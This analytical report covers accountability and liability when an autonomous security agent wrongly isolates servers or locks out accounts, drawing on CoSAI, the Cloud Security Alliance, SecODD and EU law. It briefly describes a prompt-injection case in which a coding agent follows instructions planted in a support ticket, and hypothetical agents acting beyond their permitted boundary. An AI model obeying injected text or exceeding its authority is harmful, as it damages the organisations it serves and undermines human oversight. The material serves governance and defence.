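CoSAI's summary of the framework (2026) applies this method to an agent that negotiates contracts with suppliers. The agentic platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning, and the application developer is responsible for the guardrails on what the agent can agree to. The organisation is accountable for the business rules and for deciding when a person steps in.

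The method works less well between the application developer and the agentic provider. The provider is at fault if its software drops the instruction about five isolations, and the developer is at fault if it never wrote the limit. But the developer's guardrail might allow each agent five isolations while the provider's software splits a large investigation among ten parallel agents, which together isolate 50 laptops. The fault then lies in how the two components combine, because each worked as documented.

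CoSAI's component tables suggest that the application developer should be accountable for that combination, since the developer is already accountable for the application's design and the security of its integrations. Treating the agent's overall behaviour as part of the design would restore a single accountable party, but it means setting aside the sentence about sharing responsibility. This arrangement also suits the customer, who usually has a contract with the security vendor but not with the vendor's suppliers. The question does not arise if the security vendor built both parts.

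CoSAI recommends contract clauses in which agentic providers accept accountability for decisions across domains, but it recommends them only for L5. These clauses would also be useful at L4.

CoSAI offers a prompt that instructs an AI model to produce the responsibility matrix and never leave accountability ambiguous. A model given that instruction will probably fill every cell, even where the customer and vendor have never agreed who is responsible. The rest of CoSAI's playbook is more useful because it includes steps for organisations to update their vendor contracts and rehearse incidents before relying on the division of responsibility.

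### The Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance builds on its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 247 control objectives that it distributes among five roles in the supply chain:

- The cloud service provider supplies the computing.
- The model provider supplies the model.
- The orchestrated service provider connects models with other services.
- The application provider supplies the finished product.
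- The AI customer puts it to use.

The alliance designed that catalogue for AI services in general, before there were agents that could remember earlier work, call other organisations' tools and hand tasks to other agents. Agent 3SRM maps the same roles onto ten layers of an agent system to find gaps. Its main addition is the Agent Owner, the entity with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions".

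Non-delegable means the owner can hand over the work but still has to answer for it. Suppose the company's agent asks a second agent to search the sign-in logs. The second agent reads the wrong machine's logs, so the first isolates the billing server. The owner answers for the outage, even if nobody at the company knew there was a second agent. By the same logic, hiring a managed provider to run the agent at night wouldn't transfer the accountability.

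An "entity" may be a whole company, and naming a company doesn't identify a person to call. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* quotes a stricter rule from Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report*: "No environment should ever have an agent without a human to answer for it." In the invented company, the chief operating officer would answer for the agent.

The alliance's summary doesn't equate the Agent Owner with the AI customer. For a bought security product, the deploying organisation is the natural owner, because it decided to let the agent act on its systems. But a vendor that runs one agent for a hundred customers and can change it quickly also looks like an owner, so the contract should specify which party is the owner.

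Under Agent 3SRM, the Agent Owner is accountable for every action, while at CoSAI's L4 the vendor's side is accountable for how the agent behaves. This apparent disagreement shrinks once the parties specify to whom each is accountable. If a faulty detection delays payroll, employees can only go to their employer, but the employer can go to the vendor. The employer can be fully accountable to its staff for the late wages while the vendor is accountable to the employer for the faulty detection.

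### Who answers for the agent's identity?

An agent needs an account to act, and many organisations haven't given it one of its own. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) covers a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Agents had a dedicated identity at 36% of organisations, used a shared or generic service account at 43%, and operated under a person's identity at 31%. Respondents could give several answers.

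In the same survey, 28% of organisations said security or IT is responsible when an agent does something unintended, 25% said development or engineering, and 18% said business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. If the billing server goes offline and the log shows only a service account that three tools share, the company first has to find out which tool took it offline.

TecnoAndroid doesn't name the two sets of guidance that assign ownership of identity, but they are probably Microsoft's and CoSAI's. Microsoft puts identity and access in the usage layer, which is the customer's responsibility. CoSAI makes the customer accountable and the platform provider responsible. The two differ less than the comparison implies, since both expect the customer to be accountable for the result. Both refer to identity and access in general, which could mean employees' accounts, the agent's account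 or both.

Under CoSAI's framework, agentic providers build the system for setting an agent's permissions, developers implement the access boundaries, and organisations define the business rules. According to TecnoAndroid, AWS makes whoever assembles the system responsible for permissions. A customer could follow any of these frameworks and still find that nobody has decided when the agent's credential expires.

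The comparison also says that Anthropic considers authentication and permissions between agents still an open challenge. Anthropic's post doesn't say this; it says only that agents working in parallel raise new questions about how people can follow and steer them. The claim may come from the more technical submission to NIST that the post mentions.

An example in TecnoAndroid shows why ownership of an agent's identity matters. A coding agent reads a support ticket in which an attacker has planted instructions, then changes code on GitHub using a developer's token. The software running the agent processes the instructions, the connector that supplied the ticket receives a token, and GitHub records a developer submitting code. No supplier sees the whole sequence, and the identity is the only element common to every step. One owner can therefore limit what that identity may do, set its expiry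 date and revoke it everywhere.

Even a dedicated identity may not be enough to trace an action to an agent. Microsoft gives agents their own identities in Entra, its sign-in service, but according to TecnoAndroid it attributes risky activity to the user when an agent acts on that user's behalf. An access policy aimed at the agent doesn't cover those requests either. If a security agent isolates a server on behalf of an analyst, the action could be recorded as the analyst's, even if the analyst was asleep at the time.

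### One payroll server under five frameworks

Suppose the invented company now lets its agent isolate any server that nobody has labelled critical. The IT department set up a new payroll server last month and forgot to label it critical. On the night of the 28th, the payroll run rewrites thousands of files. The agent classifies this as ransomware and isolates the server, and wages go out a day late. The agent, which the company bought as a finished product, operates at CoSAI's L4.

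In the table, "inferred" marks an answer that follows from a general rule, because the guidance doesn't mention the point directly.

| Guidance | Missing label | The agent's decision | Identity and permissions | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Customer (inferred from its duty to govern data and use) | Customer, according to TecnoAndroid | Customer | Provider for the AI service, customer for payroll (both inferred) |
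| AWS, as TecnoAndroid describes it | Not stated | Whoever assembled the system | Whoever assembled the system | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Silent | Silent on who answers | Customer chooses permissions; silent on who owns the identity | Silent |
| CoSAI | Organisation (inferred from its duty to set boundaries) | Developer and agentic provider share accountability | Organisation accountable, platform provider responsible | Each party repairs its own controls, and the organisation maintains the response plan; silent on the payroll itself |
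| Agent 3SRM, in the Cloud Security Alliance's summary | Not stated | Agent Owner | Agent Owner for what the agent does with them; ownership of the identity not stated | Not stated |

None of the five frameworks makes the vendor responsible for the missing label. Depending on the framework, responsibility for the decision could fall to the customer, the vendor, the vendor's supplier or an owner the parties still have to name.

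Recovery has the most gaps. Reconnecting the server may not be enough, because isolating it may have stopped the payroll run halfway, with only some payments sent. Restarting the run could then pay some employees twice. SiliconANGLE's analysts call recovery perhaps the least mature part of their model, because systems can be running again before anyone trusts the business records. They want the customer to decide in advance who can declare it safe to resume. For payroll, that should be someone in finance.

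The table also has no obvious place for the setting that let the agent treat an unlabelled server as safe to isolate instead of asking first. The vendor should answer for that default if it shipped the product without pointing it out, but the company should if it accepted the setting after the vendor explained it at installation. In both cases, the vendor remains responsible for the mistake about ransomware and the company for the forgotten label. Splitting the wrong isolation into these smaller decisions gives clearer answers than any single row of the table.

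### Who wrote the guidance?

Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic sell the products that their guidance covers, so they are setting their own share of responsibility and have a reason to emphasise the customer's choices. That emphasis isn't necessarily wrong. Anthropic also concedes that its safeguards, taken together, are no guarantee, which a company interested only in shifting blame might have left out.

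CoSAI's paper is a group effort, but it is not neutral. CoSAI credits contributions from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic, IBM and others, and the reviewers include people with Google, Amazon and Dell addresses. These are all technology companies that use AI themselves, but none is a hospital or a car rental firm with a small IT department. The paper lists benefits vendors can expect, such as faster sales and lower support costs. CoSAI cautions that the paper doesn't necessarily represent every member's views.

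The framework moves accountability towards application developers and agentic providers as autonomy rises, so vendors probably didn't write it purely to protect themselves. Model providers fare better because their share doesn't grow with the agent's autonomy, though they answer for the model's weaknesses and documentation at every level. Several contributors make models, and some of those also sell agents, so they would carry the extra accountability in that role.

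The Cloud Security Alliance is a nonprofit that offers training and certificates, so it gains if companies adopt its terminology and controls. SoftwareOne advises reading Microsoft's division carefully rather than accepting it as settled, and it sells help with doing so. None of these five frameworks was written by a party with no stake in how responsibility is divided, and there may be no independent framework this detailed.

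Nor do the authors settle who pays. CoSAI explicitly leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts and the law.

### Is it fair to make the customer answer for a model it cannot inspect?

SoftwareOne points out that the customer had no say in how the model's maker trained it. The chief operating officer can't examine the model to find out why it mistook a payroll run for ransomware, and can't correct it. Only the vendor or its supplier can do either, so they seem the better candidates for final accountability.

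Some suppliers accept very little responsibility. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake. TecnoAndroid describes a similar pattern among makers of coding agents, who can see more of what an agent does than anyone else but leave responsibility with the user.

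Blame can also shift to employees lower in the customer's organisation. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) takes its title from a term that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced in 2019. The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and a worker can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails. SmarterArticles warns that naming a single owner may put the blame on the nearest employee, who approved the system but didn't design it and had little power to stop it. This could easily happen to the SOC manager in the invented company.

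But the company doesn't need to see inside the model to control what the agent can do. If it had withheld permission to isolate servers, no error in the model could have stopped payroll this way. Only the company was also in a position to know what the new server did.

If the vendor had final accountability, it would also have to decide how much a late payroll matters to another company's staff. More likely, it would protect itself by refusing to isolate any server, even where isolation would stop ransomware.

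This argument justifies making the customer accountable for its decision to use the agent and for the limits it set, but it doesn't justify making the customer solely accountable. SiliconANGLE's analysts expect the vendor to take responsibility for the integrity of its product, including tested defaults, clear controls, reliable records and a way to recover the product itself. If the vendor's detector mistakes ordinary payroll activity for ransomware, the customer has to answer to its employees, but it should be able to demand that the vendor explain and correct the error.

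The person accountable for an agent also needs the means to oversee it. CoSAI's evidence for L4 includes regular tests of a kill switch, which the customer can run only if the product has one. When SiliconANGLE's analysts asked AJ Shipley of CrowdStrike about a kill switch, he said the company had no generalised one, as he understood the question. His alternative was to give agents permissions only when they need them. The analysts didn't treat this as a defect, and narrow permissions may well prevent more harm than a switch that someone has to reach in time. But an executive who can neither stop the agent nor see its error rate shouldn't accept responsibility for it.

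A large bank can insist on both before it buys, but a ten-person firm has to accept the standard terms or risk having nobody to contain an attack at night. The complaint about fairness is mostly justified for the small firm, though the firm can still keep the agent away from its one payroll server.

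## How can responsibility be traced after a wrong action?

An executive who answers for an agent may have to explain why it took the wrong server offline. The frameworks describe what each party should have done, but an investigator needs to know what each party did. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), from South Korea's National Security Research Institute and Soongsil University, proposes a way to find out, adapting an idea from self-driving cars.

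A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its driving system should work. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, includes limits on environment, geography and time of day. If a system designed for dry motorways in daylight crashes on an icy lane at night, investigators can ask why it was driving there. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposed extending the idea to AI in general. SecODD applies it to agents that act to contain attacks.

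### The agent's boundary

The boundary is a list of permitted combinations of assets, times, data and actions. Kang and colleagues give this example for a company's SOC:

| | Within the boundary | Outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | Computers not used for live services, sandboxed accounts | Access roles for live systems, services that customers use |
| Times | Normal supervised operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
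| Data | Public, internal, low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Observing, alerting, slowing traffic, isolating one machine | Revoking credentials across the organisation, changing policy across several customers' systems |

An agent could isolate a test machine at noon but not during a migration. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent may only give advice. The agent's authority can also expand temporarily. For example, it might be able to isolate a live server if there is a severe ransomware warning and fresh proof that the software involved is genuine.

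The agent is always in one of four control states. In the Advisory state, it proposes actions and a person decides. In Reversible Automated, it acts alone if staff can undo the action within a set time, such as by releasing a quarantined computer within minutes. In High-Impact Automated, it takes serious actions that someone authorised beforehand and people must review afterwards, such as freezing a service account (one that software uses to sign in) on a critical system. In Halt, the agent stops and keeps only minimal permissions.

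### Who had to do what

SecODD records each party's role, authority, duty and evidence. An investigator can then compare a party's duties with the records it can produce.

| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploying organisation, through its SOC supervisor | Suspend the agent or move it to a safe state | Write the boundary, approve high-impact actions, rehearse overrides and rollback | Versions of the boundary, approval records, drill results |
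| Vendor | Send urgent updates, withdraw playbooks | Test the product within its operating limits, disclose known limits, deliver updates on time | Model and policy versions, test reports, update records |
| Managed provider | Hold back actions that await approval | Monitor as agreed, preserve telemetry, cooperate with investigators | Escalation log, service reports |

Kang and colleagues then define due care by seven conditions. They call these conditions a Mitigation Safe Harbor, but they don't propose that meeting them should give anyone legal immunity.

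1. The organisation has declared a boundary, with version numbers and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions beforehand and can review them within a set time.
3. Independent tests, including attacks and trial runs, cover the declared boundary.
4. Logs reveal any tampering.
5. The organisation installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. More than one way to override the agent works, and staff regularly rehearse overrides and rollback.
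7. The organisation reports incidents to a competent registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

### A migration mistaken for ransomware

In one of the paper's two scenarios, an agent in the Reversible Automated state detects files being renamed in bulk on a critical application server. It disconnects the server, ends its sessions and freezes a service account. But the renaming was part of a migration the company had approved, and disconnecting the server disrupts a service for customers.

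The agent acted outside its boundary, according to Kang and colleagues, because the boundary didn't include the migration. A qualified person could have intervened in time, and the rollback worked. They find that three parties each failed to supply something:

- The deploying organisation hadn't passed its planned changes to the product.
- The vendor's side hadn't dealt with the detector's sensitivity to shifts in the incoming data.
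- The infrastructure provider hadn't delivered logs of a high enough standard to serve as evidence.

The last finding seems inconsistent with the paper's audit, which gives the scenario a pass on evidence. The audit requires only 95% of the necessary records, so the missing logs may have been among the other 5%. That allowance is risky because an investigation that needs 40 records passes with 38, even if one of the missing two would have shown whether the agent received the migration notice.

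Kang and colleagues propose that the agent should only advise when it lacks information about planned changes, and that it should need two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything. It would lose permission to act alone after repeated false positives on the same kind of critical asset.

### A mass lockout after clock drift

In the other scenario, an agent has permission to revoke every credential in the organisation. Employees sign in with one-time codes that depend on the current time. After maintenance, the clocks no longer agree, so correct codes start to fail. The agent mistakes the burst of failures for an attack with stolen passwords and locks everyone out, and only then asks for human attention.

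The review identifies four failures: no signal that maintenance was under way, no test of what happens when clocks drift, a late escalation and no cap on the number of accounts. The paper doesn't assign responsibility for each failure, but its list of duties suggests an answer. The deploying organisation should have supplied the maintenance signal and should not have granted such a broad permission. The vendor should have tested for clock drift, or at least disclosed that it hadn't. Whoever was monitoring, which could be the organisation or a managed provider, was responsible for the late escalation. Responsibility for the missing cap depends on whether the product offered one.

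Kang and colleagues would remove organisation-wide revocation from the agent's normal authority. The SOC supervisor and the person in charge of identity systems would both have to approve any high-impact action on accounts. During maintenance or a clock fault, the agent would only advise or stop, leaving narrower measures such as slowing sign-in attempts or asking users for further proof.

That last rule, like a kill switch, gives an intruder a way to disable the agent, in this case by disturbing a clock or setting a false maintenance flag. An intruder who learns the date of a migration also knows when containment will be slow. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes a related point about the driving analogy, which is that engineers can list weather, road types and speeds in advance but can't easily do the same for a contested military setting.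 Cyber defence is somewhere in between. A company can list its servers and maintenance windows, but an intruder, unlike bad weather, can wait until the agent is outside its operating limits. Someone should therefore be on duty to take over whenever the agent loses its power to act.

### A score for the deploying organisation

SecODD also combines the findings into a score:

L = α × [outside the boundary] + β × (1 − P) + γ × [due-care conditions violated]

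Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. P is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the agent within the time limit. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. A higher L means the deploying organisation bears more responsibility.

The table uses illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with invented values of P.

| | Migration, P = 0.9 | Lockout, P = 0.1 | Lockout, if it also violates due care |
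| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the boundary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Little chance to intervene | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Due care violated | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| L | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

For the lockout, Kang and colleagues mention only the first two terms, but 0.97 seems to fit their rules better. Their second condition requires authorisation before a high-impact action, and here the escalation came too late.

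A company can estimate P from its records. If the on-call lead responded within the limit to 36 of 40 overnight drills, P is about 0.9 at night. However, the company also sets the limit, and extending it from five minutes to 30 would raise P and lower L without making anyone safer. The limit should therefore depend on how fast the harm grows.

P also measures only the opportunity to intervene. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. If the on-call lead caught mistakes at the same 13.6% rate as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the chance of an effective intervention in the migration would fall from 90% to about 12%, and L would rise from 0.53 to 0.76.

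### Does the score measure the right thing?

Changing the weights can reverse which case scores higher. Suppose another agent stays within its boundary but acts when nobody could intervene. With the weights above, its L is 0.30, lower than the migration's 0.53. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, its L would be 0.60 and the migration's would be 0.26. Neither set is more correct, because the choice depends on whether policymakers worry more about agents exceeding their limits or agents acting when nobody can intervene.

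The paper's classification of the migration as reversible is also doubtful, because the agent froze a service account on a critical server, which closely resembles the paper's example of a high-impact action. High-impact actions need approval from two people. If nobody gave that approval, the due-care term also applies, and L rises from 0.53 to 0.73. An investigator should classify each action separately, because the disconnection may be reversible even if the account freeze isn't.

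More seriously, the boundary term can reward a careless company. The migration counts as outside the boundary only if the company had ruled out letting the agent act during migrations or without information about planned changes. If it had declared that the agent could isolate anything at any time, the same mistake would have been within the boundary, and L would have been 0.03. The third due-care condition helps a little, because a wider boundary needs more testing, but the formula doesn't measure whether the boundary was sensible.

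The same term can also penalise a careful company. If the company correctly excluded the server but a fault in the product made the agent isolate it anyway, L still rises by 0.5 because the action was outside the boundary, even though the vendor caused the breach. It would be fairer to assess separately whether the company set reasonable limits and whether the product stayed within them.

Kang and colleagues avoid some of these problems by limiting the purpose of L. L describes only the deploying organisation's side, and it isn't a formula for damages, so a score of 0.53 doesn't mean the company should pay 53% of the cost. The other parties' shares come from the records of authority, duty and evidence. Those records are the more useful part of the proposal because they identify a specific missing signal or test that someone can add.

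No one has shown that the method works in practice, either. The two scenarios are thought experiments, and the passes and failures follow from the paper's assumptions about them. Kang and colleagues say that the weights and thresholds need adjusting with data from trial runs, override drills and real incidents.

### What if the product had no field for planned changes?

The paper faults the deploying organisation for failing to pass on the migration. It doesn't consider whether the product had anywhere to put that information. The answer changes who was at fault:

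- If the product had a field and the company left it empty, the company failed to supply the context.
- If the company filled in the field and the agent ignored it, the vendor's product failed.
- If there was no field but the vendor had said so clearly, the company should have switched the agent to advice only for the night, provided the product allowed this.
- If there was no field and the vendor never mentioned it, most of the fault is the vendor's, because its duties include disclosing known limits.

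In the last case, the vendor could argue that the customer might have wondered how the product would know about a routine migration without being told. But the vendor was better placed to notice the gap, since it knew what information its detector used and could expect every customer to move a server eventually. The customer's share of responsibility grows if a trial run had already shown the agent proposing to isolate a server during a migration.

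If the boundary excluded migrations and everything else was the same, L would be 0.53 in all four cases.

### Which records each side must keep

To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs records from several organisations. For the migration, they would include:

| Question | Record | Who usually holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had the company approved the migration? | Change calendar | Deploying organisation |
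| Did the agent receive that information? | Everything the agent was given as input | Vendor, or the company if the product exports it |
| Why did the agent suspect ransomware? | Alerts, confidence scores, and the versions of the model, instructions and playbook | Vendor, and possibly the model's maker |
| What allowed it to freeze the account? | Permissions at that moment | Identity or cloud provider |
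| Could someone have stopped it? | Paging records and override tests | Deploying organisation or managed provider |
| What did the outage interrupt? | Orders, payments and complaints | Deploying organisation |

The company might conclude from its calendar alone that the agent had ignored the migration, while the vendor, seeing only the agent's inputs, might conclude that nobody had planned one. An investigator with both records can see that the migration was planned but the information never reached the agent, and can then check the connection between the systems.

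The same split appeared in April 2025, when administrators at various organisations reported mass lockouts from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), one locked-out user describes finding in the audit log that a component called MACE Credential Revocation had forced the account to sign in again at 05:01 UTC. A Microsoft process had added that component to the organisation's systems at 05:00:42 on 19 April.

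The customer's log recorded what had acted and when, but the reason was in Microsoft's records. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*, Microsoft had found that it was storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, when it should have stored only information about the tokens. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft addresses Entra ID token logging issue alerts to protect users* adds that Microsoft invalidated the tokens, and that this set off false warnings of compromised credentials.

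Microsoft dated the warnings to the morning of 20 April, a day later than the customer's log suggests. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that the company was giving users different explanations. Microsoft's records also couldn't show what work the lockouts had interrupted.

In the clock-drift scenario, fault depends on whether the agent asked for help before or after the lockout, but the drift that broke the sign-in codes may also have put the wrong times in the logs. Investigators therefore need at least one log timestamped by an unaffected clock.

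Ordinary software logs often lack what an investigator needs, because developers write them to find bugs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these logs from audit records, which must show what a system did and under whose authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what an audit record should contain, including the task, the permissions in force when the agent acted, the rule that allowed the action and any approval. If one agent hands work to another, the record must also preserve the chain of delegation.

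SecODD holds the deploying organisation responsible for logging failures. This is too simple, because the organisation can't keep a record that the product never creates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors, divides the work more sensibly: the agent's developer builds the logging, the deploying organisation configures and protects it, and whoever coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent.

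Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers keep a change log for each version and details of every tool the agent used. They also recommend giving investigators secure access to the same version of the model to recreate the incident. Investigators can't do this once the vendor or its supplier has retired the model.

Records can also expire. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. If a company discovers a wrongful isolation in its quarterly review, the model maker may have no copy of the records. The security vendor should save the relevant inputs whenever the agent takes a containment action, and keep them at least until the customer has reviewed the action.

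### Can each side trust the other's records?

Each party has a reason to present its records favourably, and an intruder who controls the agent has a reason to erase them. SecODD therefore requires records to be kept in a store that the agent can't rewrite. For high-impact uses, it recommends a one-way connection that lets records into the store but can't be used to change them.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own records to an aircraft crew's logbook. The crew may be honest, but investigators also want a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. For an agent, the paper proposes a hardware component that confirms which system wrote the log. The comparison doesn't fully fit here, because the security vendor is the manufacturer and may be a party to the dispute, so the hardware should come from another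 company and someone independent should read the results.

Tracing an action across organisations also requires joining their records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a broken attribution chain, in which agents from different organisations interact but each organisation logs only its own part. It recommends a shared way to identify agents, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a digital signature from each organisation on its own records. A signature stops an organisation from changing its account later without being noticed, but doesn't prove that the recorded action happened. For one company and its vendor, a common incident number in both logs might be enough to start with.

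### From a complete record to a cause

Even perfect records have to be interpreted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error mistakes the point where someone detected a failure for its cause. In the migration, the last visible error is the isolation, but the cause may be a calendar connection that stopped working weeks earlier.

AI is so far unreliable at finding the cause of a wrong action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best automated method correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a better method, but finding the step remains markedly harder than finding the agent.

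Better records make it easier to trace a failure to its source. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested automated methods for doing this on 220 failures of general-purpose and coding agents. With full records, one method identified the responsible component in 66% of cases and the decisive step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and details of the system's setup, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. None of these agents was a security product, but a vendor's output log might leave out the same information. The human experts who labelled the failures also sometimes disagreed at first, especially about the decisive step.

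Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that component. This makes sense for repairing software. If applied to people, it could put all the blame for the migration on an on-call lead who had ten minutes to reconnect the server and didn't realise anything was wrong, even though the company and the vendor had left the calendar disconnected for months. SecODD's question about who could have prevented or detected each failure is better here because it can have more than one answer. The lead may have missed a chance to limit the damage, but that doesn't excuse the company and the vendor for leaving the calendar disconnected.

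## Who is legally liable for the damage?

An investigation may find that the company and the vendor both left the change calendar disconnected, but that finding doesn't settle which of them pays for the outage. Suppose the product wrongly isolates the invented company's billing server for a day, at a cost of $400,000. Four branches of law could be relevant:

| Branch of law | Who can act | What they must show | Who would probably bear the $400,000 |
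| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulatory duty | A regulator | Someone broke a rule | The company; any fine comes on top and goes to the state |
| Contract | The company, against the vendor | The vendor broke a promise | The vendor up to the contract's limit, then the company |
| Negligence | Anyone to whom the vendor or company owed a duty of care | Carelessness caused the harm | Usually the company, because many courts restrict claims for purely financial loss |
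| Product liability | In the EU, an injured person | A defect caused a listed type of damage | The company, because business losses aren't on the list |

In every row of the table, the company bears the loss first and has to find a way to pass it on. The answers can change with the country and the wording of the contract.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates "providers", who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and "deployers", who use one under their own authority. In security, these are normally the vendor and the deploying organisation. If the system counts as high-risk, four articles divide most of the work between them:

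- **Article 13** requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, the arrangements for human oversight and the way to collect logs.
- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to override or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.
- **Article 25** determines when someone else takes over the provider's duties. It also requires a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of its components, such as a model maker.
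- **Article 26** requires the deployer to follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant.

These duties closely match the division of responsibility needed in the billing server case. The vendor would have to disclose the product's accuracy, and the company would have to keep its change calendar current if the product uses it.

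However, most security products are probably not high-risk. Protecting an ordinary company's billing server is not one of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. The list does include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. But under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so a water company's security agent should not qualify if cybersecurity is its only purpose. The recital's examples of safety components are water pressure monitoring systems and fire alarm control systems in cloud computing centres.

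Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but don't bind by themselves, and this one is in some tension with the Act's text. The definition adopted in 2024 includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. An agent that wrongly disconnects a pump controller could do exactly that. A court would probably follow the recital for an ordinary security product, but its protection is weaker in at least three cases:

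- The product also controls a physical process, so its purpose isn't solely cybersecurity.
- The product monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour, for example to find insiders who steal data. The Act lists that use separately, under employment.
- A water company takes a general security agent and puts it in charge of pump safety. Under Article 25, the water company could then become the provider itself. The original vendor would have to cooperate with it, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out turning the product into a high-risk system.

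Even where the duties apply, they are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the postponed uses.

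The company couldn't recover the $400,000 under the Act in any case, because the Act lets regulators fine providers and deployers but gives the company no right to compensation. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a large firm, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A breach of Article 13 could still help the company's case in another court, because it would be evidence that the vendor withheld something it should have disclosed.

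### NIS2, DORA and Singapore's framework

Two other EU laws apply to many organisations, whether or not they use AI. The first, NIS2, is a directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 20 requires an organisation's management body to approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures. National law must also allow managers to be held liable if the organisation breaks the directive's risk-management rules. Executive approval of security measures is therefore partly a legal requirement for a company under NIS2, and an engineer who switches on autonomous response without it may expose the directors to liability.

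NIS2 also defines an incident as an event that compromises, among other things, the availability of data or services, even if no attacker is involved. If a wrong isolation severely disrupts an electricity company's operations, the company may have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Managed security providers are subject to NIS2 too, so the provider that ran the agent overnight may have its own duties.

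DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. It gives a financial firm's management body ultimate responsibility for managing technology risk. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its own regulatory obligations. If a vendor's mistake stops a bank's payments, the bank can't avoid responsibility to its regulator by blaming the vendor.

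DORA gives the bank some help, though. Under Article 30, the contract must require the supplier to assist during an incident related to its service, either at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. For critical or important functions, the contract must also include performance targets, rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and notice of developments that could seriously affect the service. The bank can therefore cite the law when it asks for notice of a new AI model, whereas a car rental firm has to negotiate for it.

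Singapore has taken a softer approach through voluntary guidance. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and that organisations check whether that approval still works in practice. It also advises organisations to settle responsibilities with outside suppliers in their contracts.

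The framework doesn't create a new right to sue, and it leaves organisations answerable for what their agents do. If an agent took down a Singaporean company's billing server, the ordinary law of contract and negligence would decide who paid. A judge might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. That could count against a company that let its agent isolate servers without approval, and against a vendor whose product offered no way to require approval.

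### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, which removes an old doubt about whether a program could be a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In technically complex cases, a court can presume some of this if the claimant would otherwise find it excessively difficult to prove.

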